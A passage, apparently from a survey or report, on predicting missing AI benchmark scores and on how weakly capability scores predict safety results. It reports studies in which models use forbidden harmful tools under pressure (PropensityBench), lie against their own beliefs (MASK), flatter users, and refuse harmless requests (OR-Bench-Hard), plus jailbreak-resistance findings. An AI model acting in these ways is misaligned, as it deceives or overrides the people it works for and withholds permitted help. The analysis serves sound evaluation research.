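### Whether the predictions rank models correctly

Many leaderboard readers care more about which of two models did better than about the exact scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in the hidden scores and compared every pair of models on the same benchmark if at least one of the two scores was a prediction. The share of pairs in the right order depended on how far apart the true scores were:

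| Smallest true gap included | Pairs in the right order | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference | 83.8% | 589,830 |
| 1 point | 86.3% | 561,283 |
| 2 points | 88.0% | 531,498 |
| 5 points | 92.1% | 454,090 |

The first and last rows imply that accuracy is much lower for close pairs. About 136,000 pairs had a true gap of less than five points. If the percentages applied to all pairs together, the predictions would put roughly 494,000 pairs in the right order, including 418,000 with a gap of at least five points. That leaves 76,000 correct among the close pairs, or 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. This figure is rough because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks, but it suggests that the predictions are little help in telling which of two models with similar scores is better.

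Predictions were also less reliable at the top of the rankings. In the median benchmark, the completed leaderboard recovered 72 percent of the models that belonged in the top tenth and 84 percent of those in the top 30 percent. A list of the "safest" tenth of models based on estimates of similar quality would leave out more than a quarter of the models that belong on it. Real lists would probably leave out more, because the completed leaderboards in the test still included the half of the scores that had not been hidden.

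### Revealed scores that count as perfect predictions

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked how few benchmarks a developer could run and still predict the rest. For their matrix, they chose five that test science, knowledge, programming and reasoning: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. The median error over the whole matrix was 3.9 points when these scores were known, compared with 4.5 points for a set of five cheaper benchmarks.

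These two figures are lower than the main result partly because of how the test counts errors. The test reveals the scores on the five chosen benchmarks but still counts them as predictions with zero error. Suppose a model has ten scores and the test reveals four. The errors on the six hidden scores are 1, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 points, with a median of 7. Counting the four revealed scores as zero errors lowers the median to 2.5.

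In general, if a share r of the scores is revealed, the pooled median falls at this point in the distribution of hidden errors:

p = (0.5 − r) / (1 − r)

When r is 40 percent, p is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17 percent. The reported "median" is then about the 17th percentile of the errors on hidden scores, and five out of six real predictions have larger errors.

The effect is moderate in the five-benchmark test. Five scores for each of 84 models make at most 420 revealed cells, or 16 percent of the total, so the 3.9 points lie at about the 40th percentile or a little above. The choice of benchmarks also makes the result look better, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos picked the five that worked best on this matrix and then measured the error on the same matrix. They warn against treating the figure as a test on new data. Since a revealed score has no error, the selection can also favour a benchmark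 just because it is hard to predict, even if it helps little in predicting the others.

The zeros matter much more in the test on newly released models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, each with more than 20 known scores. For each one, they trained BenchPress only on earlier models, revealed some of the new model's scores and predicted the others. The median error for a typical model was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

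Ten revealed scores are a large share of the total for some models and a small share for others:

| Model | Known scores | Share revealed | Percentile of hidden errors | Reported median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 48% | 5th | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 43% | 12th | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | 40% | 17th | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 37 | 27% | 31st | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 15% | 41st | 4.2 |
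| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 13% | 43rd | 5.7 |

Ten of Grok 3 Beta's 21 values are zeros, so its median error is the smallest of its 11 real errors, which makes it appear to be the easiest of these models to predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's median is the third smallest of its 15 real errors. The models with the lowest reported errors are mostly the ones with the fewest scores to predict.

The published results allow a rough correction. The median model of the 27 has 34 known scores, so when ten are revealed, the reported figure falls at about the 29th percentile of the errors on hidden scores. If those errors were normally distributed, their median would be about 4.6 points instead of 2.6. With five scores revealed it would be about 6.0 instead of 4.8, and with one, 9.5 instead of 9.2. Revealing more scores still helps, but with ten revealed, BenchPress is probably about as accurate on a new model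 as in the main test, rather than nearly twice as accurate.

### A stricter way of counting errors

*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, published in October 2026, excludes revealed scores when calculating the prediction error. It tests MatrixFormer, a neural network trained entirely on artificial tables, on the older version of the BenchPress data that Smola used. The test removes a tenth of the AI models at a time, reveals their scores on up to 15 selected benchmarks and predicts their other known scores. Only about a third of the table's cells contain a score, so 15 benchmarks would reveal about five scores per AI model if the missing scores were evenly spread.

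The error measure is also stricter. It is the square root of the average squared error, so one miss of 20 points counts as much as 16 misses of 5 points. It is expressed in standard deviations, so errors can be compared across benchmarks with different spreads.

| Data | MatrixFormer | Joint regression |
|---|---|---|
| BenchPress, 34% filled | 0.907 | 1.179 |
| Nine merged collections, 31% filled | 0.608 | 0.717 |
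| Tests of text-embedding models, 77% filled | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| MMLU subjects, complete | 0.290 | 0.271 |

On the BenchPress data, Smola's joint regression did about as well as guessing each benchmark's average. MatrixFormer, a newer network, had 23 percent lower error, and it had the lower error in 44 of 45 combinations of selection rule and number of revealed benchmarks. On the complete MMLU data, the simpler regression did better, so MatrixFormer seems to help mainly when many scores are missing.

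These figures can't be converted into points, and the comparison did not include BenchPress's method. Still, on similar data, predictions were only modestly better than guessing the average when the test revealed few scores and penalized large misses more heavily. Results for two prediction methods are comparable only if they come from the same kind of test.

### What makes a score hard to predict

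BenchPress's errors are about 40 times larger for the hardest model to predict than for the easiest. To find out why errors vary, Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested seven possible explanations for differences between benchmarks and nine for differences between models. Eight of the 16 held up under both error measures after a correction for multiple testing.

Three of the eight, already mentioned, concern benchmarks: widely varying scores, few known scores and no closely related benchmark. In a related experiment on 23 well-covered benchmarks, the median error was 5.8 points with five models' scores visible on the target benchmark and 4.7 points with 20. The 80 percent intervals narrowed from 32 to 23 points.

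The other five concern models. Errors are smaller for models with many known scores, for models that closely resemble another model, for high-scoring models, and for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Having recent models in the training data also helps. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the newest third of the models, training on the middle third gave better results than training on the oldest.

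Most of these factors suggest larger errors for safety benchmarks. Few developers report safety scores, and a test of refusals may not closely resemble any test of mathematics or coding. But if almost every model does well on a safety benchmark, its scores are easy to guess because they vary little. Model size showed no clear effect, but only 25 models had published sizes, so the analysis could have missed an effect.

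Zeng and Papailiopoulos connect their result with a study by Zhang and colleagues, who found the same dependence on similar models when predicting a full benchmark score from 50 of its questions. In one of that study's examples, which uses the image-recognition test ImageNet, regression more than halved the error of a simple sample average when the earlier models covered the full range of accuracy. When all the earlier models scored below 80 percent, the predictions became much worse for new models above that level.

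Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a new model's answers matched those of the earlier models. The prediction methods tended to make larger errors when the answers matched less often. The simple sample average did not depend on similarity, since it uses only the new model's own answers. The sizes of these errors do not apply to the harder task of filling an empty cell, but that task probably depends at least as much on similar models.

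New models are the most likely to lack safety scores, and they may also differ most from earlier models. Developers can change a model's safety training without changing its capability much. A method trained on Z.ai's older models, for example, would probably not have predicted the company's large jump on AIR-Bench.

### Errors on safety and factuality benchmarks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not give BenchPress's error for safety benchmarks as a group, so there is no published safety figure to compare with its overall error of 4.6 points. They show errors for individual benchmarks only in a chart of 49 columns, 35 of which have a median error below 15 percent of the true score.

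Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix has one column explicitly named for safety, "Safety (OLMES suite)". Their appendix includes a simpler test of this column. They paired each benchmark with the one other benchmark that correlates with it most strongly and fitted a line between the two.

| Benchmark | Closest other benchmark | Correlation | Median error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts (made-up facts) | LongFact-Objects | 0.997 | 0.4 |
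| LongFact-Objects (made-up facts) | LongFact-Concepts | 0.997 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | GraphWalks | −0.79 | 2.8 |
| MRCR v1 (long documents) | SimpleQA | 0.68 | 4.9 |
| Safety (OLMES suite) | HumanEval | 0.62 | 5.8 |

Safety scores correlate most strongly with scores on HumanEval, a coding test. The correlation is 0.62, so a line predicting safety scores from HumanEval scores explains about 39 percent of the variation in safety scores. The other 131 benchmarks in this comparison all have a closer match. For the median benchmark, the closest match correlates at 0.97 and explains about 94 percent of the variation.

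The 5.8-point error comes from one line fitted to one other benchmark, not from BenchPress, so it is not directly comparable with 4.6. BenchPress might do better by using all of a model's scores. But the line was tested on the same scores it was fitted to, which usually makes errors look too small.

Even the correlation of 0.62 may be too high, because it is the best of many candidates and a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks have about a 7 percent chance of a correlation of 0.85 or stronger, positive or negative. With 30 unrelated candidates, there is a nearly 90 percent chance that at least one reaches that level. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn about this problem. In their data, a test of professional work and a test of web search correlate at 0.99, but only five models had scores on both.

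The factuality results are mixed. The two LongFact tests measure how often a model makes up facts about concepts and about objects, so they are almost two halves of one test. An operator with a result on one could estimate the other very accurately. This is weak evidence that factual accuracy can be estimated from mathematics or coding scores. FACTS Grounding has one of the lowest loadings on general capability, which suggests that this would be harder. The paper gives no separate figure for TruthfulQA.

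The code and the data needed for a safety breakdown are public. The released *benchpress score matrix* lists each benchmark's category and whether the paper's matrix included it. A researcher could hide the known safety scores, predict them and report the errors separately, though one column would be too little for a general conclusion about safety.

### Correcting predictions with a measured sample

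Predictions are much safer to use if a tester runs the model on part of the benchmark and corrects the predictions with the results. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, describes a way to do this. It uses a table with one column per question instead of one per benchmark. Earlier models have answered most of the questions, and the new model has answered a random sample of them.

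CollabEval first uses matrix completion to predict the new model's result on every question. It then measures how far off the predictions are on the sampled questions and corrects the overall average by that amount:

estimate = average prediction on all questions + average of (measured result − prediction) on the sampled questions

Suppose a refusal benchmark has 1,000 harmful requests and a tester runs 100 of them. Matrix completion predicts that the model will refuse 80 percent of all 1,000. For the 100 sampled requests, it predicted 82 percent, but the model refused only 70. The predictions were 12 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 12 = 68 percent. Keeping the 100 observed results and filling in the other 900 with predictions would have given 78.8 percent.

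CollabEval predicts each sampled result without using that result, which keeps the correction fair. It gives the predictions less weight when they are less informative, and uses only the sample average when they are worthless. In large samples, its estimate is therefore at least as precise as one from the sample alone.

Fisch and colleagues tested this on five capability benchmarks, including MMLU, translation and software engineering. With small samples, CollabEval's confidence intervals for a single model's score were on average more than 20 percent narrower than those from the sample alone, and more than 30 percent narrower on the best benchmark. Narrowing the interval by 20 percent using the sample alone would take about 1.6 times as many questions, and narrowing it by 30 percent would take about twice as many. CollabEval's intervals contained the true score close to the intended 90 percent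 of the time. Filling the gaps with uncorrected predictions did not achieve this coverage and sometimes gave a larger error than using the sample alone.

Zhang and colleagues had tried a similar correction a year earlier. The correction was the only method they tested that consistently beat a plain sample average even when the new models were stronger than all the earlier ones. The improvement shrank as the gap between the new and earlier models grew, because the predictions became less useful.

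The main advantage for missing safety scores is that the correction does not depend on why a score is missing. If developers publish only good results, the predictions will be too favourable, but results on the sampled questions will lower the estimate. However, somebody has to run the model, so CollabEval cannot fill a cell from other benchmark results alone.

The sample must also be random. Fisch and colleagues assume that whether a result is available does not depend on the question. Safety tests can violate this assumption when the grading model refuses to judge some answers, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with more than a quarter of one model's HarmBench answers. If the ungraded answers are mostly the harmful ones, the sample will make the model look too safe, and the correction will carry that error into the final estimate.

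## How well capability scores predict safety scores

Published safety scores are scarce, so most estimates of missing ones would have to rely on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests. Safety scores follow capability scores much more closely on some kinds of safety test than on others.

### The "Safetywashing" study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison of capability and safety scores. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mainly measure capability, which would let a developer present a more capable model as a safer one. They call this safetywashing.

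To test this, they gave each model a single capability score. They collected results on 12 benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics and common sense, and standardized each column. Principal component analysis then found the weights that make the weighted sum of the 12 results vary as much as possible between models:

capability score of model m = w<sub>1</sub>z<sub>m1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>z<sub>m2</sub> + … + w<sub>12</sub>z<sub>m12</sub>

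Here z<sub>mb</sub> is model m's standardized score on benchmark b, and the squared weights sum to 1. If all the weights were equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. This single score captured 71 percent of the variation among 26 chat models and 78 percent among 27 base models, which have not been trained to hold conversations.

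Ren and colleagues then turned every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score. These are some of their results for chat models:

| What the test measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
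| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Fair decisions about different groups | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Resisting jailbreaks refined by another model | TAP | −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking dangerous biological knowledge | WMDP | −0.88 |

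Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability, but that share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. They included QuALITY, a reading test that some researchers use to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They also included Chatbot Arena, whose correlation with capability is 0.62, because it measures whether people like a model's answers. Other researchers treat both as capability tests.

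The paper calls correlations below 0.40 low, including negative ones such as MACHIAVELLI's −0.50. This makes sense for its purpose, since a developer cannot improve such a score just by making a model more capable. The sign doesn't matter for prediction, so WMDP, at −0.88, is about as predictable from capability as QuALITY, at 0.89.

Small differences between tests can greatly change how well capability predicts their scores, so an operator can't judge this from a benchmark's subject. On BBQ, a social bias test, the correlation with capability is −0.37 for questions whose text doesn't contain the answer and 0.77 for questions whose text does. Results also vary between measures of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One measure of calibration error has a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy on a knowledge test, and 0.03 among base models.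 Another measure, the Brier score, has a correlation of 0.96 because it also rewards accuracy directly.

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and many were small. Later studies used newer models and more tests of how models behave.

### Choosing a harmful shortcut under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests what models would do if they had dangerous abilities. It contains 979 scenarios about hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and AI systems copying themselves. Each scenario has six versions with different kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a financial loss, for a total of 5,874 tasks.

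In each task, a model acts as an agent with two tools that would each complete the job, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and explain the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the model learns that the error is not its fault. It then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. The PropensityScore is the percentage of tasks in which the model uses the harmful tool at any point. The tools are simulated and easy to use, so a model cannot look safe just because it lacks the skill to do harm.

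The 12 models' PropensityScores ranged from 10.5 percent for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an average of 46.9 percent. Sehwag and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 with the models' LMArena ratings, which come from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The correlation is very weak, and its direction is unclear because the main text describes it as a correlation with safety, while a figure caption describes it as a correlation with the PropensityScore itself.

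The ratings would help little in estimating a missing score. Guessing the average PropensityScore for each of the 12 models gives a typical error of 25.7 points (the standard deviation), and a line fitted to the ratings would reduce this to 25.6. With only 12 models, however, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, which rules out a very close link between these ratings and safety under pressure but not a moderate one.

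### Accuracy, honesty and flattery

A model can know the facts and still lie, so operators may not be able to estimate how truthful it is from its capability, despite TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.81. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured lying separately from factual knowledge. For each of 1,500 claims, such as one about the US poverty rate in a given year, they asked the model neutrally what it believed. In a separate prompt, they gave it a reason to say something false. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's own belief, whether or not that belief was correct.

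Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (Spearman correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Computing power is only a stand-in for capability, and the developer's training choices also matter. In one comparison of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6 percent of cases, and Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0 percent.

Hallucination, in which a model confidently gives a false answer, also differs from a lack of knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them to answer only if they were confident. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get fully right:

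hallucination rate = wrong answers / (partly correct + wrong + unanswered)

GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39 percent of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 81 and 64 percent. GPT-5 therefore gave a wrong answer to about 49 percent of all questions and Grok 4 to about 39 percent. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 percent correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26 percent. Jackson and colleagues concluded that general capability does not reliably predict a low hallucination rate, although they do not report a correlation coefficient.

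More capable models were more sycophantic in *Safetywashing* (2024), but a later study found the opposite. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested whether 11 models would "prove" false mathematical statements. The stronger models did so less often, with a Pearson correlation of −0.68 between general usefulness and sycophancy.

Newer training may explain part of the change, but the tests also measure different things. The older test checks whether a model repeats the user's preferred answer. The newer one requires a model to notice that a theorem is false, which takes both mathematical skill and a willingness to disagree. An operator who used the 2024 relationship to estimate results on the 2025 test would have ranked the models roughly backwards.

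TruthfulQA went through a similar reversal before 2024. Larger models at first scored lower because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, but even larger models scored higher. A prediction method trained before such a reversal can be badly wrong afterwards, even if it passed a hold-out test at the time.

### Resisting attacks

*Safetywashing* found weakly to moderately negative correlations between capability and jailbreak resistance, from −0.28 to −0.43. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found positive correlations, 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 in an expanded panel of 41.

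*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, higher scores on a general knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the study removed average differences between models and between languages. So a model that knows more in German than expected is not also harder to attack in German. An operator could not use a model's knowledge score in one language to estimate its missing safety score in that language.

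Differences between models still matter when estimating a missing model's score, so the −0.47 has some relevance. But it reflects only ten models, so the 100 combinations make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other, though the Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. A general capability score would probably not reveal such a large difference in effort, since developers can add safeguards without making a model more capable.

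### Careful agents and incapable agents

If a benchmark counts every harmless outcome as safe, weak AI agents may get good safety scores because they can't operate a phone well enough to do much damage with it. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) avoids this by measuring two things separately in risky moments: whether the agent takes a relevant action at all, and how often its choice is safe when it does.

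Across eight models, performance on ordinary phone tasks correlated at 0.91 (Pearson) with taking a relevant action but only 0.24 with choosing safely. Claude Opus 4.6 came third on ordinary tasks and first on safe choices, at 88.0 percent. With so few models, the 0.24 estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.81.

Suppose one agent acts in half of all risky situations and chooses safely 60 percent of the time when it does. It causes harm in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent of situations. A second agent always acts and chooses safely 75 percent of the time, so it causes harm in 25 percent of situations, more than the first agent even though its choices are safer. A single safety score would combine how often an agent acts with how safely it chooses when it does, and capability would predict one of these much better than the other.

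*LPS-Bench* (2026) found that, among agents that use computers, models that follow instructions better generally behaved more safely, even though the study left out tasks the agents failed to carry out. The trend was clearest among proprietary models, and the paper names safety training as one likely reason. If the companies with the most capable models also invest most in safety training, capability and safety can rise together without one causing the other. Capability scores would then be a poor basis for estimating the safety of a capable model from a company that invests less in safety training.

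Among models from the same company, a gain in capability can also come with a much smaller gain in safety, or even a loss. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores 15 models on advice about human rights in everyday situations, including whether the advice could cause physical or social harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the benchmark's own capability measure but 0.09 lower on the harm score, where higher is safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on the harm score.

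In *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI used in education, safety scores correlated at −0.35 with general capability scores across nine models. The three American models were all among the bottom four for safety, while general-purpose Chinese models led. With so few models, the developer's country or the choice of questions could easily produce a correlation of that size.

Reliability under disturbance is also hard to infer from capability scores. *AgentPerturb* (2026) measures the percentage of its normal score that an agent loses when something interferes with its work. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the Artificial Analysis capability index, yet one lost more than ten times as much as the other on a test of professional work. Averaging the scores of similar models would have given both nearly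 the same estimate.

### Dangerous knowledge

Knowledge that could help someone build a weapon correlates with capability more strongly than almost any other safety measure. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge related to dangerous work in biology, chemistry and hacking. When Ren and colleagues scored it so that less knowledge meant a safer model, the correlations with capability were −0.88, −0.81 and −0.86. This is expected, since a model that is good at biology in general will also know more about its dangerous parts.

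Newer results from the UK AI Security Institute point in the same direction. It reports that models first outperformed biologists with PhDs on its open-ended questions in 2024 and now exceed the expert baselines by up to 60 percent. Their success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10 percent in early 2024 to 50 percent. These figures show progress over time and do not include a correlation between models.

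Capability scores may give a reasonable estimate of a model's access to hazardous information, but the evidence on jailbreaks suggests that they are a poor guide to whether it will refuse inappropriate requests for that information. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) examines both, and treats a high score on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions as a sign of greater access.

### From a correlation to a prediction error

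A correlation can sound more useful than it is. If an operator predicts safety scores from capability scores with a straight line, the typical error is

remaining spread = √(1 − r²) × original spread,

where r is the Pearson correlation and the original spread is the standard deviation of the safety scores. The original spread is also the typical error of guessing the average for every model, so √(1 − r²) shows how much of that error remains.

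| Relationship | Correlation | Variation explained | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena rating and harmful choices under pressure | 0.10 | 1% | 99.5% |
| Phone skills and safe choices | 0.24 | 6% | 97% |
| Knowledge and attack success across languages | −0.47 | 22% | 88% |
| General usefulness and sycophancy about false theorems | −0.68 | 46% | 73% |
| Illustrative value | 0.78 | 61% | 63% |
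| Illustrative value | 0.89 | 79% | 46% |

If safety scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of 0.78 with capability scores leaves a typical prediction error of 6.3 points, and a correlation of 0.89 leaves 4.6. Halving the error from 10 points to 5 requires a correlation of 0.87. These figures are best cases because they leave out uncertainty about the fitted line.

All the *Safetywashing* results for the capability score are Spearman correlations. The formula does not apply directly to these, because they ignore how many points separate the models. In the earlier example with a Spearman correlation of 1, the formula would give an error of zero, but the best straight line leaves 58 percent of the original spread. Spearman and Pearson correlations differ by less than 0.02 if both sets of scores are normally distributed, but safety scores that bunch up near 100 percent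 are far from normal, so the difference can be larger.

The formula does work for ranks, provided one predicts a model's place instead of its score. Among 26 models without ties, guessing the middle place for everyone gives a typical error of 7.5 places. These are the errors that would remain with some of the *Safetywashing* correlations:

| Benchmark | Spearman correlation | Typical error in places |
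|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology) | −0.88 | 3.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 4.4 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | 5.6 |
| Jailbreaks refined by another model | −0.43 | 6.8 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 | 7.1 |

Even for TruthfulQA, a model's estimated rank out of 26 would typically be off by more than four places. For jailbreaks, using the capability score reduces the error by less than one place compared with a blind guess.

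A correlation measured on very different models also exaggerates how well capability scores can predict safety differences between similar models. The 2024 panel ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of the time. Suppose the Pearson correlation across such a mixed group is 0.81, and an operator cares only about leading models, whose capability scores are half as widely spread. If the same regression line and the same scatter around it apply to the leading models, the correlation among them falls to 0.57. The prediction error in points stays the same, but it rises from 59 to 82 percent of the error from guessing the group's average.

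### The dilemma

The better capability scores predict a safety score, the less new information the safety score adds. In a linear fit, capability explains a share r² of the variation in safety scores and leaves 1 − r² unexplained. That unexplained share is both the new information in the safety test and the source of the prediction error, so an operator can't accurately estimate a safety score from capability if the safety test adds a lot of new information.

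Across the studies, capability predicts WMDP and TruthfulQA results fairly well but barely predicts choices under pressure. *BrokenMath* falls in between, with capability explaining 46 percent of the variation in sycophancy. Estimates of sycophancy would therefore be somewhat useful on average but could miss the models that matter most. DeepSeek-V3.1 ranked fifth of the 11 models in general usefulness but was the most sycophantic, and a line fitted to usefulness would have estimated it to be less sycophantic than average.

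A safety score estimated only from capability is a capability score on another scale. Suppose an operator adds half a point of estimated safety for every point of capability. If a developer raises a model's capability score by ten points, its estimated safety score rises by five, although nobody has tested its safety. The capability gain then appears as a safety gain, which is safetywashing even if the developer made no claim about safety.

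The dilemma applies only to estimates made from capability alone. Other kinds of evidence, such as another safety test, might predict the part of a safety score that capability does not. The low-rank methods described earlier do not avoid the dilemma as easily, because their two factors come mostly from capability scores.

A low correlation with capability also doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation close to zero, and its results would be worthless. Ren and colleagues likewise say that their low correlations show only that a benchmark measures something other than general capability.

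A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. A false answer about a medicine can hurt a patient whether the cause is ignorance or dishonesty. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues argue that researchers should spend less effort on problems that more capable models will probably solve anyway. That advice is about research priorities, and a company choosing a model today still needs to know how often the model is wrong.

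Dangerous knowledge is the clearest case, because the risk from it grows as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A capability score could have warned the companies that the risk was rising, but they had to test the model itself to decide whether it was dangerous enough to need more safeguards and whether those safeguards worked.

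## How well one safety benchmark predicts another

Capability scores leave much of a model's safety unexplained, so an operator might instead estimate a missing safety score from the model's other safety scores. In 2026, several research groups ran the same models on several safety benchmarks and compared the results. None of them tested this kind of estimate by hiding whole benchmark scores and predicting them, so they don't report how many points off the estimates would be, but their correlations show which pairs of tests could support an estimate.

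### Three factors behind eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted their item response formula to each of eight benchmarks separately, which gave every model one ability estimate per benchmark. They then looked for latent factors that could explain the correlations among the eight abilities, using the 134 models that had a valid grade on every question. One factor explained 47 percent of the variation, two explained 69 percent, and three explained 77 percent.

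| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests | How answers are graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | refusing harmful requests | language model |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests that look harmful | language model |
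| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | avoiding common falsehoods | text-similarity model |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | matching of fixed phrases |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | health requests whose risk depends on context | matching of fixed phrases |

Refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so an operator can learn almost nothing about a model's truthfulness from how readily it refuses. Refusal strictness correlates more strongly with contextual harm, at 0.65.

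What a benchmark tests doesn't reliably indicate which factor it belongs to. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, yet they are spread over all three factors. Grading methods match the factors more closely. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use language models as graders, and both in the contextual harm group use phrase matching. The factors may therefore partly reflect differences between graders, though eight benchmarks are too few to test this pattern, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't discuss it.

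The number of factors is also uncertain. Some statistical criteria favour three and others two, so the researchers consider it firmly established only that there are at least two. They add that their names for the factors are summaries, which nobody has validated as real traits.

### Estimates that ignore the sign

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89. If a model has no result on one of them, predicting it from the other with a fitted line gives a typical error 46 percent as large as guessing the average would. No other pair of separately designed safety benchmarks correlates much more strongly.

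Both benchmarks also correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. Scales must run in the same direction before columns are averaged, but higher is already better on all three benchmarks, so this step does not remove the negative correlation.

Suppose models average 70 on OR-Bench-Hard with a standard deviation of 15, and the correlation with HarmBench is −0.7. One model scores one standard deviation above average on HarmBench but has no OR-Bench-Hard result. A fitted line predicts a score of 70 − 0.7 × 15 = 59.5. An operator who assumes the model does equally well on both tests would estimate 85, one standard deviation above average. For models like this one, that estimate would be 25.5 points too high on average.

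The typical error from carrying a score over in this way is

error = √[2(1 − r)] × original spread,

where r is the correlation between the tests and the original spread is the error from guessing the average for every model. With r = −0.7, carrying the score over gives an error 1.84 times as large as that guess. The fitted line gives 0.71 times. A correlation of −0.7 is therefore quite useful for prediction, but only to a method that learns the sign.

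Regression estimates the relationship between two tests from the data, provided enough models have taken both. Other methods can miss it. BenchPress, for example, relies mostly on a model's average level when few of its scores are known. If a model had only high scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, its estimate for OR-Bench-Hard would probably be high as well. A leaderboard that averages whatever scores are available has the same problem, because it implicitly ranks the model as if its missing score equalled the average of the others.

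Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much a benchmark's sign matters when predicting a composite score. They averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then used 25 well-chosen questions to predict how models rank on that average. The predicted ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with the full one. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard before averaging raised the correlation to 0.96. For a composite of all eight benchmarks and 25 random questions, the same change raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than they got from any more sophisticated way of choosing questions.

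The reversed composite is easier to predict, but it measures how readily a model refuses requests, harmful or not, rather than safety in the usual sense. An operator estimating missing scores is better off keeping the columns separate and letting the method learn that one falls as another rises. The problem extends beyond over-refusal. AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56, so a high score on a refusal test can go with a low score on a truthfulness test.

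### Benchmarks with the same subject

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks on which the top models barely differed from the median model, and four whose scores depended mainly on whether models followed the answer format. They grouped the remaining 48 by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, and calculated Spearman correlations between all pairs of benchmarks.

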